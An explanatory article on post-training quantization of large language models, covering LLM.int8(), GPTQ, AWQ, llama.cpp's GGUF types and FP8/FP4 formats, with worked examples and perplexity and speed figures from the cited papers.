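# Post-training quantization and running large AI models on consumer hardware

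## Storing a model in fewer bits, and the 8-bit method LLM.int8()

Post-training quantization (PTQ) shrinks an AI model that has already been trained. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, consists mostly of billions of stored numbers, and PTQ rewrites those numbers with fewer bits each. The smaller model needs less memory and often runs faster, but its numbers differ slightly from the originals. PTQ is especially useful to people who run open-weight models (models whose numbers anyone can download) on their own computers, because a laptop or an ordinary graphics card has far less memory than the servers companies use.

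### Weights, activations and the memory they need

The stored numbers are the model's weights. *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026) gives a simple example in which an input of 2.0 is multiplied by a weight of 0.5 to produce an output of 1.0. A real model performs billions of these multiplications in layers, and each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. These values passed between layers, called activations, change with the user's input, while the weights stay the same.

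A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has its own row of activations, often thousands of them. Each position in the row, such as the 500th, is called a feature dimension. The rows for all the tokens form a matrix, or table, which the model multiplies by a matrix of weights. These multiplications make up nearly all of the model's computation.

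Developers usually release weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold an exponent, which sets the size of the number, and the rest hold its digits. The two common layouts are FP16, with 5 exponent bits and 10 digit bits, and BF16, with 8 and 7, so BF16 covers a far wider range with coarser steps. Hugging Face's *A Gentle Introduction to 8-bit Matrix Multiplication for transformers at scale* (2022) gives an example of FP16's limited range: multiplying 10,000 by 10,000 overflows it, because its largest value is around 65,000. An 8-bit integer is much cruder than either format, since it can take only 256 values, all evenly spaced.

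A model's size is its number of weights times the bytes per weight. A model with 27 billion weights at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, takes 54 GB. At 4.5 bits per weight, it takes 27 billion × 4.5 / 8 bytes, or about 15 GB. The half bit beyond 4 is for the scale, a stored factor that converts low-bit numbers back to roughly their original values. If every block of 32 weights shares one 16-bit scale, the scale adds 16/32 of a bit to each weight. Besides its weights, a running model needs memory for activations, software overhead and the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the text read so far and grows as that text gets longer.

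The engineer Chip Huyen (2023), in *Open challenges in LLM research*, called quantization "by far the most general model optimization method". She listed how much memory people needed to fine-tune a chatbot (train it further): 375 GB for GPT-3.5 in November 2022, 15 GB for the 16-bit Alpaca 7B in March 2023, and 6 GB for the 4-bit Guanaco 7B in May. Most of that drop came from using a model with 25 times fewer weights, and quantization accounted for the remaining factor of 2.5.

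PTQ quantizes finished weights without retraining them. Quantization-aware training (QAT) simulates the low precision during training or fine-tuning, so that the weights still work well after rounding. *5.1 Quantization*, a chapter from Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, names two open-weight models developed with QAT, GPT-OSS and Kimi K2 Thinking, both in 4-bit formats. The chapter treats PTQ as the only choice for engineers who start from someone else's finished weights.

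### Why smaller weights usually mean faster text

Storing a model in fewer bits saves memory, which can let it fit on a machine that otherwise couldn't hold it. The gain in speed is less obvious, since rounding numbers does not reduce how many multiplications the model performs.

Huyen's book *AI Engineering* (2025), as summarised in *Notes on ‘AI Engineering’ chapter 9* (2025), distinguishes compute-bound work, which is limited by the speed of arithmetic, from memory-bandwidth-bound work, which is limited by how fast data moves between memory and processor. A language model first reads the prompt, a phase called prefill. It processes all the prompt's tokens together, so each weight fetched from memory is used in many multiplications. In the next phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights again for every token while doing very little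 computation with them. Prefill is therefore compute-bound and decode is memory-bandwidth-bound, according to Baseten's *2.4 Calculating Inference Bottlenecks*.

When a chip generates text for a single user, reading the weights takes far longer than the arithmetic. Baseten's example is NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip that can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory. To keep its arithmetic units and memory fully busy, the chip would have to perform about 295 operations for each byte it reads. With a single user it performs only one per byte, because each 2-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. For the 27-billion-weight model, the arithmetic for one token would take about 0.05 milliseconds and reading the weights would take about 16 milliseconds. Chips overlap the two jobs, so imec's *What is your GPU* estimates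 the total time as whichever takes longer, which here is the time spent reading the weights.

That gives a rule of thumb for one user:

maximum tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

At 16 bits, the H100 has to read 54 GB per token, so it can generate at most about 62 tokens a second. At 4.5 bits, it reads 15 GB per token and the limit rises to about 220. Real speeds are lower because the chip also has to read the KV cache and convert the low-bit weights back to higher precision. Baseten says that dropping one level of precision, such as from 16 bits to 8, usually increases speed by 30 to 50 percent, though halving the bytes would suggest 100 percent.

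Companies that serve many customers can ease the bottleneck by batching requests, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each of several people. Someone chatting with a model at home has no other requests to batch. For that person, weight-only quantization, which stores the weights in few bits but still calculates in 16-bit, provides most of the available speedup. The version with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations is called W4A16. Weight-only quantization does little for prefill, which is limited by arithmetic, because the calculations are still done in 16-bit.

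### Absmax rounding, and what one large number does to it

The simplest quantization method is round-to-nearest, which moves each number to the closest allowed value without regard to the others. To use it with 8-bit integers one first has to stretch or squeeze the numbers into the range −127 to 127. Absmax scaling does this with the largest absolute value in the group, *m*. Each number *x* becomes an integer *q*:

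*q* = round(127 × *x* / *m*)

To recover an approximation of *x*, multiply *q* by *m* and divide by 127. The computer stores the integers and a single scale.

Take the values 0.5, −1.2 and 0.8. Here *m* is 1.2, and all three come back almost unharmed. Now add a fourth value, 60, to the same group, so that *m* becomes 60:

| Original value | Integer, without the 60 | Recovered | Integer, with the 60 | Recovered |
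|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53 | 0.501 | 1 | 0.472 |
| −1.2 | −127 | −1.200 | −3 | −1.417 |
| 0.8 | 85 | 0.803 | 2 | 0.945 |
| 60 | | | 127 | 60.000 |

The 60 is stored exactly, but the other values lose precision. The spacing between neighbouring levels grows from 0.009 to 0.47, so any value closer to zero than about 0.24 is rounded to zero. Most of the 256 levels lie between 1.2 and 60 in magnitude and go unused.

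This is close to what happens inside real models. Dettmers (2022), in *LLM.int8() and Emergent Features*, shows a typical row of activations in which nine values lie between −2.11 and 0.34 and the tenth is −67. Without the −67, 8-bit rounding gets one of the nine wrong, by 0.01, but with it, −0.10, −0.23 and 0.08 all become zero. He writes that repeating this over a few layers leaves "pure noise".

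Using more scales reduces this error. If we split the four values above into two blocks, (0.5, −1.2) and (0.8, 60), and give each its own scale, the 0.5 comes back as 0.501 again. Only the 0.8 still loses accuracy from sharing a block with the 60. A table can likewise have one scale for each row or column. Smaller groups confine the error to fewer values, but every scale takes up memory and adds a little computation.

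Matrix multiplication also limits where the scales can go. To compute each number in the output, the model multiplies a row of activations by a column of weights, entry by entry, and adds up the products. If the row shares one scale and the column shares another, the computer can add up the integer products first and apply both scales once at the end. A separate scale for each feature dimension of the activations would isolate a large value, but the scale would then differ from term to term, so the computer could no longer add up the integer products before applying the scales. The convenient choice is therefore one scale per row of activations and one per column of weights, which Dettmers and his co-authors call vector-wise quantization.

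### LLM.int8()

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) set out to run models with up to 175 billion weights in 8 bits without losing accuracy. Earlier researchers had studied 8-bit versions only of language models with fewer than 350 million weights, and usually had to tune the model again after quantizing it. Dettmers and colleagues found that the existing methods failed on larger models, and the paper is largely about why.

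The cause is outlier features, a handful of feature dimensions whose activations are many times larger than the rest. Ordinary activations mostly lie between −3.5 and 3.5, but in a model with 13 billion weights, the most common outlier dimension had a median value of −58. Even tiny models have a few such dimensions, but only in some layers. Between 6 billion and 6.7 billion weights, the share of layers affected jumped from 65 to 100 percent, and the share of token positions affected jumped from 35 to 75 percent. The growth looked smooth instead of sudden when measured against perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. That suggests better-trained models may have this problem at smaller sizes.

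Giving each row of activations its own scale does not solve this problem. The outliers are in the same columns for most tokens, so most rows contain some, and they badly reduce the precision of the other values in those rows. Deleting the outliers does not work either. When Dettmers and colleagues set the outlier dimensions to zero, perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000 percent, while removing seven random dimensions raised it by about 0.1 percent. Dettmers speculates that models use the outlier dimensions to switch off other features that are irrelevant in context.

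What rescues the situation is how few columns are involved. A 6.7-billion-weight model produced about 150,000 outlier values over 2,048 tokens, all of them in just 6 feature dimensions. No model up to 13 billion weights had more than 7. It is therefore cheap to treat those columns separately, and LLM.int8() does so every time it multiplies activations by weights:

1. Look through the activations and pick out every feature dimension that contains at least one value with a magnitude above 6.0.
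2. Multiply those columns by the matching rows of the weight table in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic.
3. Round all the remaining values to 8-bit integers by absmax, with one scale per row of activations and one per column of weights. Multiply the integers, then use the scales to convert the result back to 16-bit.
4. Add the two results together.

Splitting the sum this way introduces no error, because adding up the two parts separately gives the same total. All the rounding happens in step 3, after the large values have been removed. No remaining activation exceeds 6.0, so neighbouring levels are at most about 0.047 apart. More than 99.9 percent of the values still go through 8-bit multiplication. Dettmers and colleagues found by experiment that treating everything above 6.0 as an outlier was enough to stop the loss of accuracy.

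They tested the method on C4, a large collection of web text, with models of five sizes. The perplexities were:

| Method | 125M weights | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision (32-bit) | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Absmax, one scale per table | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| Absmax, row and column scales | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
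| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With plain absmax quantization, the 13-billion-weight model predicts text worse than the model half its size. Using a separate scale for each row and column recovers less than half of the lost performance, while LLM.int8() recovers all of it.

For the very largest models, the evidence comes from standard benchmarks. Hugging Face compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, two of the largest open models of 2022, on four benchmarks and found that nearly all the differences were smaller than the statistical error. These benchmarks test whether a model can choose between given answers or predict the last word of a passage, so they would not reveal small errors that build up over thousands of tokens of writing. The result was still convincing for the tasks of the time.

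LLM.int8() shrank BLOOM-176B from 352 GB at 16 bits to about 180 GB, a factor of 1.96, which is close to the theoretical factor of 2. The smaller model just fit on a server with eight 24 GB gaming cards.

LLM.int8() speeds up multiplication only for very large tables, because finding the outliers, rounding the activations and running a second multiplication all take time. For a table from a 175-billion-weight model, the whole procedure ran 1.81 times as fast as 16-bit multiplication. At 6.7 billion weights it ran at 0.86 times the speed, and at the smallest size at 0.14 times. In Hugging Face's launch tests, BLOOM-176B generated text 15 to 23 percent more slowly than in 16-bit. T5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, took 312 milliseconds per token, compared with 45 for the unquantized version, though quick fixes soon reduced the 312 to 173. The bandwidth rule therefore gives only an upper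 limit on speed, and a method that halves the bytes can still run more slowly if its extra steps take long enough.

### The bitsandbytes library

Dettmers and colleagues released the method in a free software library, bitsandbytes, and Hugging Face built it into Transformers, its widely used library for loading and running models. Making the method easy to use probably did as much to spread quantization as the algorithm did. A user adds one setting, `load_in_8bit=True`, and the software converts the weights while loading them. The method needs no further training and no calibration data, which is sample text that methods such as GPTQ and AWQ run through a model to decide how to round its weights.

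Current versions of the bitsandbytes library still include LLM.int8(). Hugging Face's *Bitsandbytes* documentation still gives 6.0 as the default threshold and lists support for NVIDIA cards from the RTX 20 series onward, Intel graphics chips, and CPUs. Setting the threshold to zero speeds the model up considerably but may reduce its accuracy.

Most of the interest, however, has moved to the library's 4-bit mode and to fine-tuning. A technique called QLoRA keeps the model's own weights fixed in 4 bits and trains only a small set of added weights. According to the documentation, this allows a 16 GB card to fine-tune a model with 13 billion weights. Machine Learning at Scale's *LLM Quantization Explained* (2026) recommends bitsandbytes for fine-tuning on a budget. For running a finished model, it recommends 4-bit GPTQ or AWQ on graphics-card servers and GGUF files on home computers. Memory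 use explains the shift. At 8 bits, the 27-billion-weight model still takes about 27 GB, more than a 24 GB card can hold, while at 4.5 bits it takes 15 GB.

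## Rounding weights to four bits: GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF files

A four-bit weight can take only 16 values, and round-to-nearest is too imprecise with so few. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reports that rounding the weights of OPT-175B this way raised its perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 8.34 to 10.54. That is worse than the 10.13 that the 13-billion-weight OPT model scores without quantization. At 3 bits, the perplexity of OPT-175B rose to about 7,300, which made the model useless.

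GPTQ and AWQ are methods for choosing better low-bit values. GGUF is a file format with its own family of 4-bit types, and it is popular with people who run models at home. People normally use each of them for weight-only quantization.

### GPTQ

GPTQ relies on the fact that rounding errors can cancel. A model never uses a weight on its own, only the sum of many weights times their inputs, so an error in one weight does little harm if another weight offsets it. For each table of weights *W*, Frantar and colleagues therefore look for a table of allowed values *Ŵ* that minimizes the squared difference between the two outputs:

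‖*WX* − *ŴX*‖²

*X* holds the activations that reach the table while the model reads calibration data, in this case 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each from web pages. Each row of *W* produces one output, and each column multiplies one input feature.

There are far too many combinations to try them all. GPTQ instead works through the table one column at a time:

1. Round every weight in the column to the nearest allowed value.
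2. Divide each weight's rounding error by the column's diagonal entry in the inverse Hessian.
3. Multiply the result by the other entries in that row of the inverse Hessian, and subtract the products from the columns not yet rounded.
4. Move on to the next column, using its shifted weights.

The Hessian here is 2*XX*ᵀ, a matrix that records how strongly each pair of feature dimensions varies together. Its inverse is used to calculate how much to adjust each remaining weight to best compensate for earlier rounding errors.

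Suppose, for example, that two weights are both 0.6 and the allowed values are whole numbers. The two inputs each have an average square of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If the errors in the weights are *e*₁ and *e*₂, the average squared error in the output is *e*₁² + *e*₂² + 2 × 0.9 × *e*₁*e*₂.

Rounding the weights separately gives (1, 1). Both errors are −0.4, and the output error is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.288 = 0.608. GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 1, but then lowers the second by 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, to 0.24, which rounds to 0. The errors are now −0.4 and 0.6, and the output error is 0.16 + 0.36 − 0.432 = 0.088, about a seventh as large. The output is more accurate even though the second weight is further from its original value, because the two inputs are nearly equal and the output therefore depends mostly on the sum of the weights. That sum was originally 1.2, and it is 1 after GPTQ,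 compared with 2 after separate rounding.

An earlier method, Optimal Brain Quantization, already compensated in this way and took about an hour to quantize a vision model with 25 million weights. Its running time grew with the cube of the number of columns, so it was too slow for large language models. Frantar and colleagues made three changes.

The first is a fixed order. In each row, the older method always rounded the weight that would do the least harm next, so each row needed its own inverse Hessian. GPTQ rounds the columns in the same order for all rows. Because the Hessian depends only on the inputs, the rows can share one inverse, which the program updates once per column instead of once per weight. In a large model this cuts the arithmetic by a factor of thousands. It reduces accuracy only slightly, probably because the older method's order left some weights until the end, when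 few others remained to compensate for them.

GPTQ also works in batches of 128 columns. If it shifted every remaining column after each rounding step, it would repeatedly rewrite a huge table while doing very little arithmetic each time, and memory bandwidth would again be the bottleneck. A column's rounding depends only on the shifts made to that column, so GPTQ can update the columns in the current batch immediately and the rest of the table once the batch is done. This takes the same amount of arithmetic but runs about ten times faster on very large models.

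The last change deals with numerical errors. Small errors accumulate over thousands of updates to the inverse Hessian until the compensation pushes weights in the wrong direction. In models with more than a few billion weights, this almost certainly ruins at least a few tables. GPTQ avoids the repeated updates by computing all the needed rows in advance with a Cholesky decomposition, which factors a matrix into a triangular matrix and its transpose. It also adds a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal for stability.

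With one scale per row, the WikiText-2 perplexities for OPT models were:

| Method | 1.3B weights | 6.7B | 13B | 66B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 14.63 | 10.86 | 10.13 | 9.34 | 8.34 |
| Round-to-nearest, 4 bits | 48.17 | 12.10 | 11.32 | 110 | 10.54 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 15.47 | 11.39 | 10.31 | 9.55 | 8.37 |
| Round-to-nearest, 3 bits | 13,000 | 5,800 | 3,400 | 6,100 | 7,300 |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 20.97 | 14.86 | 11.61 | 14.16 | 8.68 |

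Larger models, the ones people most need to shrink, generally lose less accuracy. The 66-billion-weight model is an exception, which Frantar and colleagues link to the many dead units in its early layers.

Quantizing OPT-175B took about four hours on a single A100, an NVIDIA data-centre card with 80 GB of memory. The 3-bit model also ran on one A100, using about 63 GB plus up to 9 GB for the KV cache, but a 4-bit model would not have fit. The 16-bit version needed five A100s and LLM.int8() needed three. The 3-bit model was also 3.25 times as fast as the 16-bit one. On A6000 workstation cards, which have less bandwidth, the time per token fell from 589 to 130 milliseconds, and the number of cards needed fell from eight to two.

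### AWQ

In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) started from a different observation, that a small share of the weights matters far more than the rest. When they rounded OPT-6.7B to 3 bits with one scale for each block of 128 weights, its perplexity rose from 10.86 to 23.54. (With one scale for each full row, it reached 5,800.) They then kept 1 percent of the columns in 16-bit. This lowered the perplexity only to 22.37 when they chose the columns with the largest weights, but to 11.39 when they chose the columns that are multiplied by the largest activations.

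The model multiplies a weight's rounding error by the input. An error of 0.1 therefore changes the output a hundred times as much when the input is 50 as when it is 0.5. Inputs that large do occur in a few feature dimensions, the outlier features that LLM.int8() handles separately.

A table that mixes 16-bit and 3-bit columns is awkward for hardware to process, so AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) protects the important columns another way. It multiplies them by a factor *s* before rounding and divides the matching inputs by *s*. The two factors cancel, so the scaling alone doesn't change the result. Rounding a scaled weight introduces an error that is on average as large as before, but the model now multiplies that error by an input *s* times smaller.

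For example, suppose the allowed values in a block are 0.25 apart and an important weight is 0.10. It rounds to 0, an error of 0.10. With *s* = 2, the weight becomes 0.20, which rounds to 0.25. Dividing by 2 gives an effective weight of 0.125, an error of 0.025. This gain is larger than usual; on average, doubling a weight halves its error.

Scaling works as long as the scaled weight doesn't become the largest in its block. If it does, the spacing widens and every other weight in the block loses precision. When Lin and colleagues doubled the most important 1 percent of columns in OPT-6.7B, the perplexity fell from 23.54 to 11.92. Multiplying them by 4 lowered it less, to 12.36, because the spacing changed in 21 percent of cases.

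AWQ therefore searches for a compromise. It measures the mean size of the activations in each feature dimension and sets

*s* = (mean activation size)^α

with a single α between 0 and 1 for the whole table. An α of 0 means no scaling, and 1 means the strongest. The program tries 20 values and keeps the one whose output is closest to the original. It also clips the largest weights in a block slightly if that lowers the error. The division by *s* can usually go into the preceding operation, so it costs nothing when the model runs. On OPT-6.7B at 3 bits, AWQ reaches 11.39, the same as keeping 1 percent of the columns in 16-bit.

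### GPTQ against AWQ, and their successors

Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ overfits its calibration data, adjusting weights to suit the sample text in ways that may be wrong for other text. They tested this on OPT-6.7B at 3 bits with abstracts of medical papers and emails from the energy company Enron. When the calibration text came from the other source, GPTQ's perplexity rose by 2.3 on the abstracts and 4.9 on the emails, while AWQ's rose by 0.6 and 0.5. AWQ also did better with 16 passages of calibration text than GPTQ did with 192. This makes sense, since AWQ takes only an average per feature dimension from the data, while GPTQ uses the correlation between every pair of dimensions.

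At 4 bits, the methods perform similarly. In Lin and colleagues' own tests on Llama 2 7B, with blocks of 128 weights, perplexity was 5.47 for the 16-bit model, 5.73 for round-to-nearest, 5.69 for GPTQ and 5.60 for AWQ. A later version of GPTQ, which first rounds the columns with the largest activations, scored 5.63. On the 70-billion-weight model, GPTQ and AWQ differed by 0.01. The reordering matters more at 3 bits. On the first LLaMA 7B, plain GPTQ did worse than round-to-nearest (8.81 against 7.01), while the reordered version scored 6.53 and AWQ 6.35. Rounding columns in a fixed order can therefore do more harm than it did on most of the OPT models.

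A more recent comparison favours GPTQ. In *ReQuant*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) quantized two newer models to 4 bits and averaged their accuracy on ten benchmarks. On Llama 3 8B, GPTQ scored 65.2 percent and AWQ 64.0, against 66.2 for the unquantized model. On Qwen3-14B, the scores were 70.5 and 69.2, against 71.2. They calibrated on Wikipedia text and tested on other material, so overfitting can't have hurt GPTQ much. But they gave each row a single scale and first applied a rotation that spreads outlier features over many dimensions. AWQ works by finding those large dimensions, so the set-up probably put it at a disadvantage. The evidence doesn't show that either method is better in general at 4 bits.

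Ma and colleagues designed ReQuant mainly to improve models after quantization. GPTQ never returns to a column it has rounded. ReQuant goes back over the finished table, tries moving each weight one or two steps up or down, and keeps any move that lowers the output error. Starting from (1, 1) in the two-weight case above, it would lower one of the weights to 0 and reach the same error of 0.088. On Llama 3 8B, it raised the round-to-nearest score from 61.8 to 64.0 percent, but the GPTQ score only from 65.2 to 65.6. ReQuant doesn't change the file format or the model's speed, but it increased GPTQ's preparation time from 32 minutes to 94.

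Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *G2PTQ*, changed GPTQ's goal instead. Matching the output of each table separately can still leave the whole model off course, so their method matches the output of a full layer, which contains several tables, and recalculates its correction terms before each layer. For Llama 3 8B, the average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks was:

| Method | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
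|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 66.0 | 41.6 | 29.1 |
| GPTQ | 68.4 | 64.6 | 38.6 |
| G2PTQ (slower version) | 69.4 | 66.6 | 51.2 |

The 16-bit model scores 69.8, so 4-bit methods have little left to gain on these tests. At 2 bits, even the best method loses more than 18 points. G2PTQ takes 2.2 hours and 12.5 GB of memory to quantize a model of this size, compared with 26 minutes and 4.6 GB for GPTQ.

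GPTQ and AWQ perform poorly at two bits, which allow only four values per weight. In *SEPTQ*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that the 2-bit perplexities of both methods on LLaMA-13B were too large to fit on their chart. 2-bit GPTQ lowered LLaMA-7B's average score on five multiple-choice benchmarks from 62.2 to 35.2 percent. Guessing would score about 35 percent, since two of the tests offer two answers and three offer four. SEPTQ keeps the most important 1 percent of weights unrounded, for an average of 2.1 bits per weight, and scores 48.9 percent.

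Smaller blocks also help, but their scales take up space. Frantar and colleagues quantized OPT-175B to 2 bits in blocks of 32 weights and got a perplexity of 8.94. The scales brought the total to about 2.6 bits per weight, and plain 3-bit GPTQ did slightly better, at 8.68.

### llama.cpp and GGUF

GPTQ and AWQ came from research groups with data-centre cards. According to Skila's *ggml-org/llama.cpp*, the software developer Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp, a free program for running language models, in March 2023, shortly after Meta released its first LLaMA models. Most AI software at the time needed Python, many other libraries and usually an NVIDIA card. The llama.cpp README describes plain C and C++ code with no dependencies, which runs on Apple chips and ordinary Intel and AMD processors as well as on graphics cards.

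GGUF has been llama.cpp's file format since August 2023. One GGUF file holds the weights, the model's settings and the rules for splitting text into tokens, whereas the official download of Llama 3.1 8B is a folder of more than a dozen files. The format made sharing easy because one person with enough memory can quantize a model and upload it, and everyone else can download a single file and run it. llama.cpp's support for ordinary processors mattered as much, because most computers have more main memory than VRAM.

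A GGUF file can store weights in more than twenty types. In the name Q4_K_M, the 4 is the nominal number of bits, K marks a family called k-quants, and M stands for medium, between S (small) and L (large). The older types end in a digit. Q4_0 stores one scale per block, while Q4_1 stores a scale and a minimum, so its 16 levels do not have to be centred on zero. By default, llama.cpp rounds each block on its own and, unlike GPTQ, does not adjust other weights to compensate.

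The true number of bits per weight follows from the layout. Q4_0 has one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, as in the earlier example:

(32 × 4 + 16) / 32 = 4.5 bits per weight

The extra 16-bit minimum in Q4_1 brings it to 5.0. The k-quants, which the project added in June 2023, save space by quantizing the scales as well. The code reproduced in Rust Digger's *k quants* groups 256 weights into a super-block with 12 bytes of packed scales. In Q4_K, a super-block contains 8 blocks of 32 weights. Each block has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, and two 16-bit factors for the whole super-block convert these back to their real size:

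(256 × 4 + 8 × 12 + 2 × 16) / 256 = 4.5 bits per weight

Q4_K thus gets both a scale and a minimum for every block, like Q4_1, in the space of Q4_0.

Q4_K_M mixes two formats, storing most tables in Q4_K and some of the more sensitive ones in Q6_K, which takes 6.56 bits per weight. The guide to llama.cpp's quantization tool, *quantize*, gives an average of 4.84 bits per weight for Llama 2 7B, which is the average you would get by storing one weight in six in Q6_K. The documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, *llama.cpp*, notes that a good mixture can cut the error a lot for slightly more storage.

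An early table in the same guide, now marked as outdated, shows why people took to these files so quickly. For the first LLaMA 13B, it lists:

| Type | Bits per weight | File size | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16.0 | 25.0 GB | 5.2543 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 13 GB | 5.2548 |
| Q5_1 | 6.0 | 9.1 GB | 5.2706 |
| Q4_1 | 5.0 | 7.6 GB | 5.3608 |
| Q4_0 | 4.5 | 6.8 GB | 5.3860 |

The 7-billion-weight model took 13.0 GB at 16 bits and had a perplexity of 5.9066. The larger model at Q4_0 was about half that size and predicted text much better. For someone with a fixed amount of memory, it made more sense to run a larger model at 4 bits than a smaller one at 16.

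A 2026 version of llama.cpp's *quantize* also gives speeds, here for Llama 3.1 8B on a single machine:

| Type | Bits per weight | Reading the prompt (tokens/s) | Writing (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16.00 | 923 | 29 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 865 | 51 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 822 | 72 |
| Q2_K_S | 2.97 | 799 | 90 |
| IQ2_M | 2.93 | 788 | 74 |

Quantization speeds up text generation but slightly slows prompt reading. The Q4_K_M version is 3.3 times smaller than the 16-bit version but generates text only 2.5 times as fast, because unpacking the weights takes time.

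IQ2_M belongs to the i-quants, a family for very small files. I-quants store pointers to patterns in a fixed list, called a codebook, instead of a separate number for each weight. In the type IQ2_XXS, an 8-bit index picks one of 256 patterns for the sizes of eight weights. Another 7 bits give seven of the signs, and the eighth follows because the number of minus signs is always even. Including scales, IQ2_XXS uses 2.06 bits per weight. The codebook's few entries cover useful combinations of values, but looking them up takes time, so IQ2_M generates text more slowly than Q2_K_S even though the two are almost the same size.

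At such sizes llama.cpp relies on an importance matrix. A separate tool runs calibration text through the model and records the average squared activation in each feature dimension. When the quantizer chooses scales and rounds the weights, it counts errors more heavily where the activations are large, an idea it shares with AWQ. In GPTQ's terms, the importance matrix keeps only the diagonal of the Hessian, so it records which inputs are large but not which are correlated. It works with k-quants and the older types too, and the guide highly recommends it. In one update recorded in llama.cpp's *quantize*, an importance matrix and a better mixture of types gave Llama 2 70B a lower perplexity than the previous 2-bit version, in a file 800 MB smaller. AWQ can also help with GGUF files, and Qwen describes applying AWQ's scaling before the conversion.

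Newer models have proved harder to compress. Iwan Kawrakow (ikawrakow), who wrote many of these types, reported in *New quantization types IQ2_K, IQ3_K, IQ4_K, IQ5_K* that Llama 3 models had much higher quantization errors than any he had worked with before. Q4_0 added 0.25 to the perplexity of the first LLaMA 7B. According to the Debian Linux manual page, it adds 0.47 to that of Llama 3 8B.

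## FP8 and FP4 formats, and what low precision costs in accuracy

GPTQ and AWQ usually round weights to evenly spaced integers. Newer chips can also multiply 8-bit and even 4-bit floating-point numbers, and several AI companies now release models in these formats.

### Floating-point numbers with 8 and 4 bits

A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits that set a power of two, and mantissa bits that locate the number between that power of two and the next. The notation ExMy means a format with *x* exponent bits and *y* mantissa bits.

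The usual 4-bit format, FP4, is E2M1. Two exponent bits and one mantissa bit give eight combinations:

| Exponent bits | Mantissa bit 0 | Mantissa bit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 11 | 4 | 6 |

The positive values are therefore 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the sign bit adds their negatives. Neighbouring values are 0.5 apart up to 2, then 1 apart up to 4, and then 2 apart. A 4-bit integer grid that runs from −7 to 7, scaled to reach 6, has a spacing of 0.86 everywhere. A weight of 0.4 becomes 0.5 in FP4 but 0 on the integer grid. FP4 is less accurate for a weight of 5, which becomes 4 or 6, compared with 5.14 on the integer grid.

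FP4 is more precise for small numbers and less precise for large ones. That suits language models, because most of their weights are close to zero. *Neural Network Quantization & Number Formats From First Principles* (Patel, 2024) plots some of the weights of LLaMA 65B, which form roughly a bell curve around zero.

FP8 comes in two versions, E4M3 and E5M2. E4M3 is more precise, with a maximum value of 448 and eight steps between each power of two and the next. It handles outliers much better than 8-bit integers do. In the earlier example, the group was 0.5, −1.2, 0.8 and 60, and because of the 60, 8-bit integers returned 0.472, −1.417 and 0.945 for the small values. If we scale the group so that 60 becomes 448, E4M3 returns 0.502, −1.205 and 0.804. FP8 can therefore do without the separate 16-bit multiplication that LLM.int8() uses for outliers.

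### Why chip designers want short numbers

Shorter numbers save memory and make arithmetic less work. Patel explains the reduction in work using long multiplication. Adding two *n*-bit integers takes work proportional to *n*. Multiplying them takes about *n* such additions, so the work grows with *n*², and halving the number of bits cuts it to about a quarter. Reducing this work matters because power limits many AI chips. The H100 has a theoretical peak of 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but it reaches its power limit first. NVIDIA attributes a factor of up to 16 in the 1,000-fold gain in single-chip performance over ten years to number formats. Better manufacturing, from 28 to 5 nanometres, contributed a factor of 2.5.

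According to Patel, a unit that multiplies and adds in FP8 takes 40 to 50 percent more silicon than one for 8-bit integers. Multiplying two floating-point numbers is easy, since the chip adds the exponents and multiplies the short mantissas. Adding them is harder, because the chip first has to shift one mantissa to line up with the other and then normalize the result. Designers accept the larger unit because FP8 is more accurate near zero.

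### MXFP4 and NVFP4

Seven positive values can't cover the range of a whole table of weights, so FP4 formats give each small block its own scale. The two main formats differ in the size of the block and the precision of the scale:

| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights per block | 32 | 16 |
| Block scale | 8 bits, powers of two only | 8 bits, FP8 (E4M3) |
| Additional scale | none | one 32-bit number per table |
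| Bits per weight | (32 × 4 + 8) / 32 = 4.25 | (16 × 4 + 8) / 16 = 4.5 |
| Chips that multiply it directly | NVIDIA Blackwell, AMD CDNA4 | NVIDIA Blackwell |

MXFP4 is an industry standard from the Open Compute Project, and NVFP4 is NVIDIA's own format. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include consumer cards such as the RTX 5090, and AMD's CDNA4 data-centre chips can multiply FP4 values directly. Other chips can store weights in FP4 but must convert them to a longer format before multiplying.

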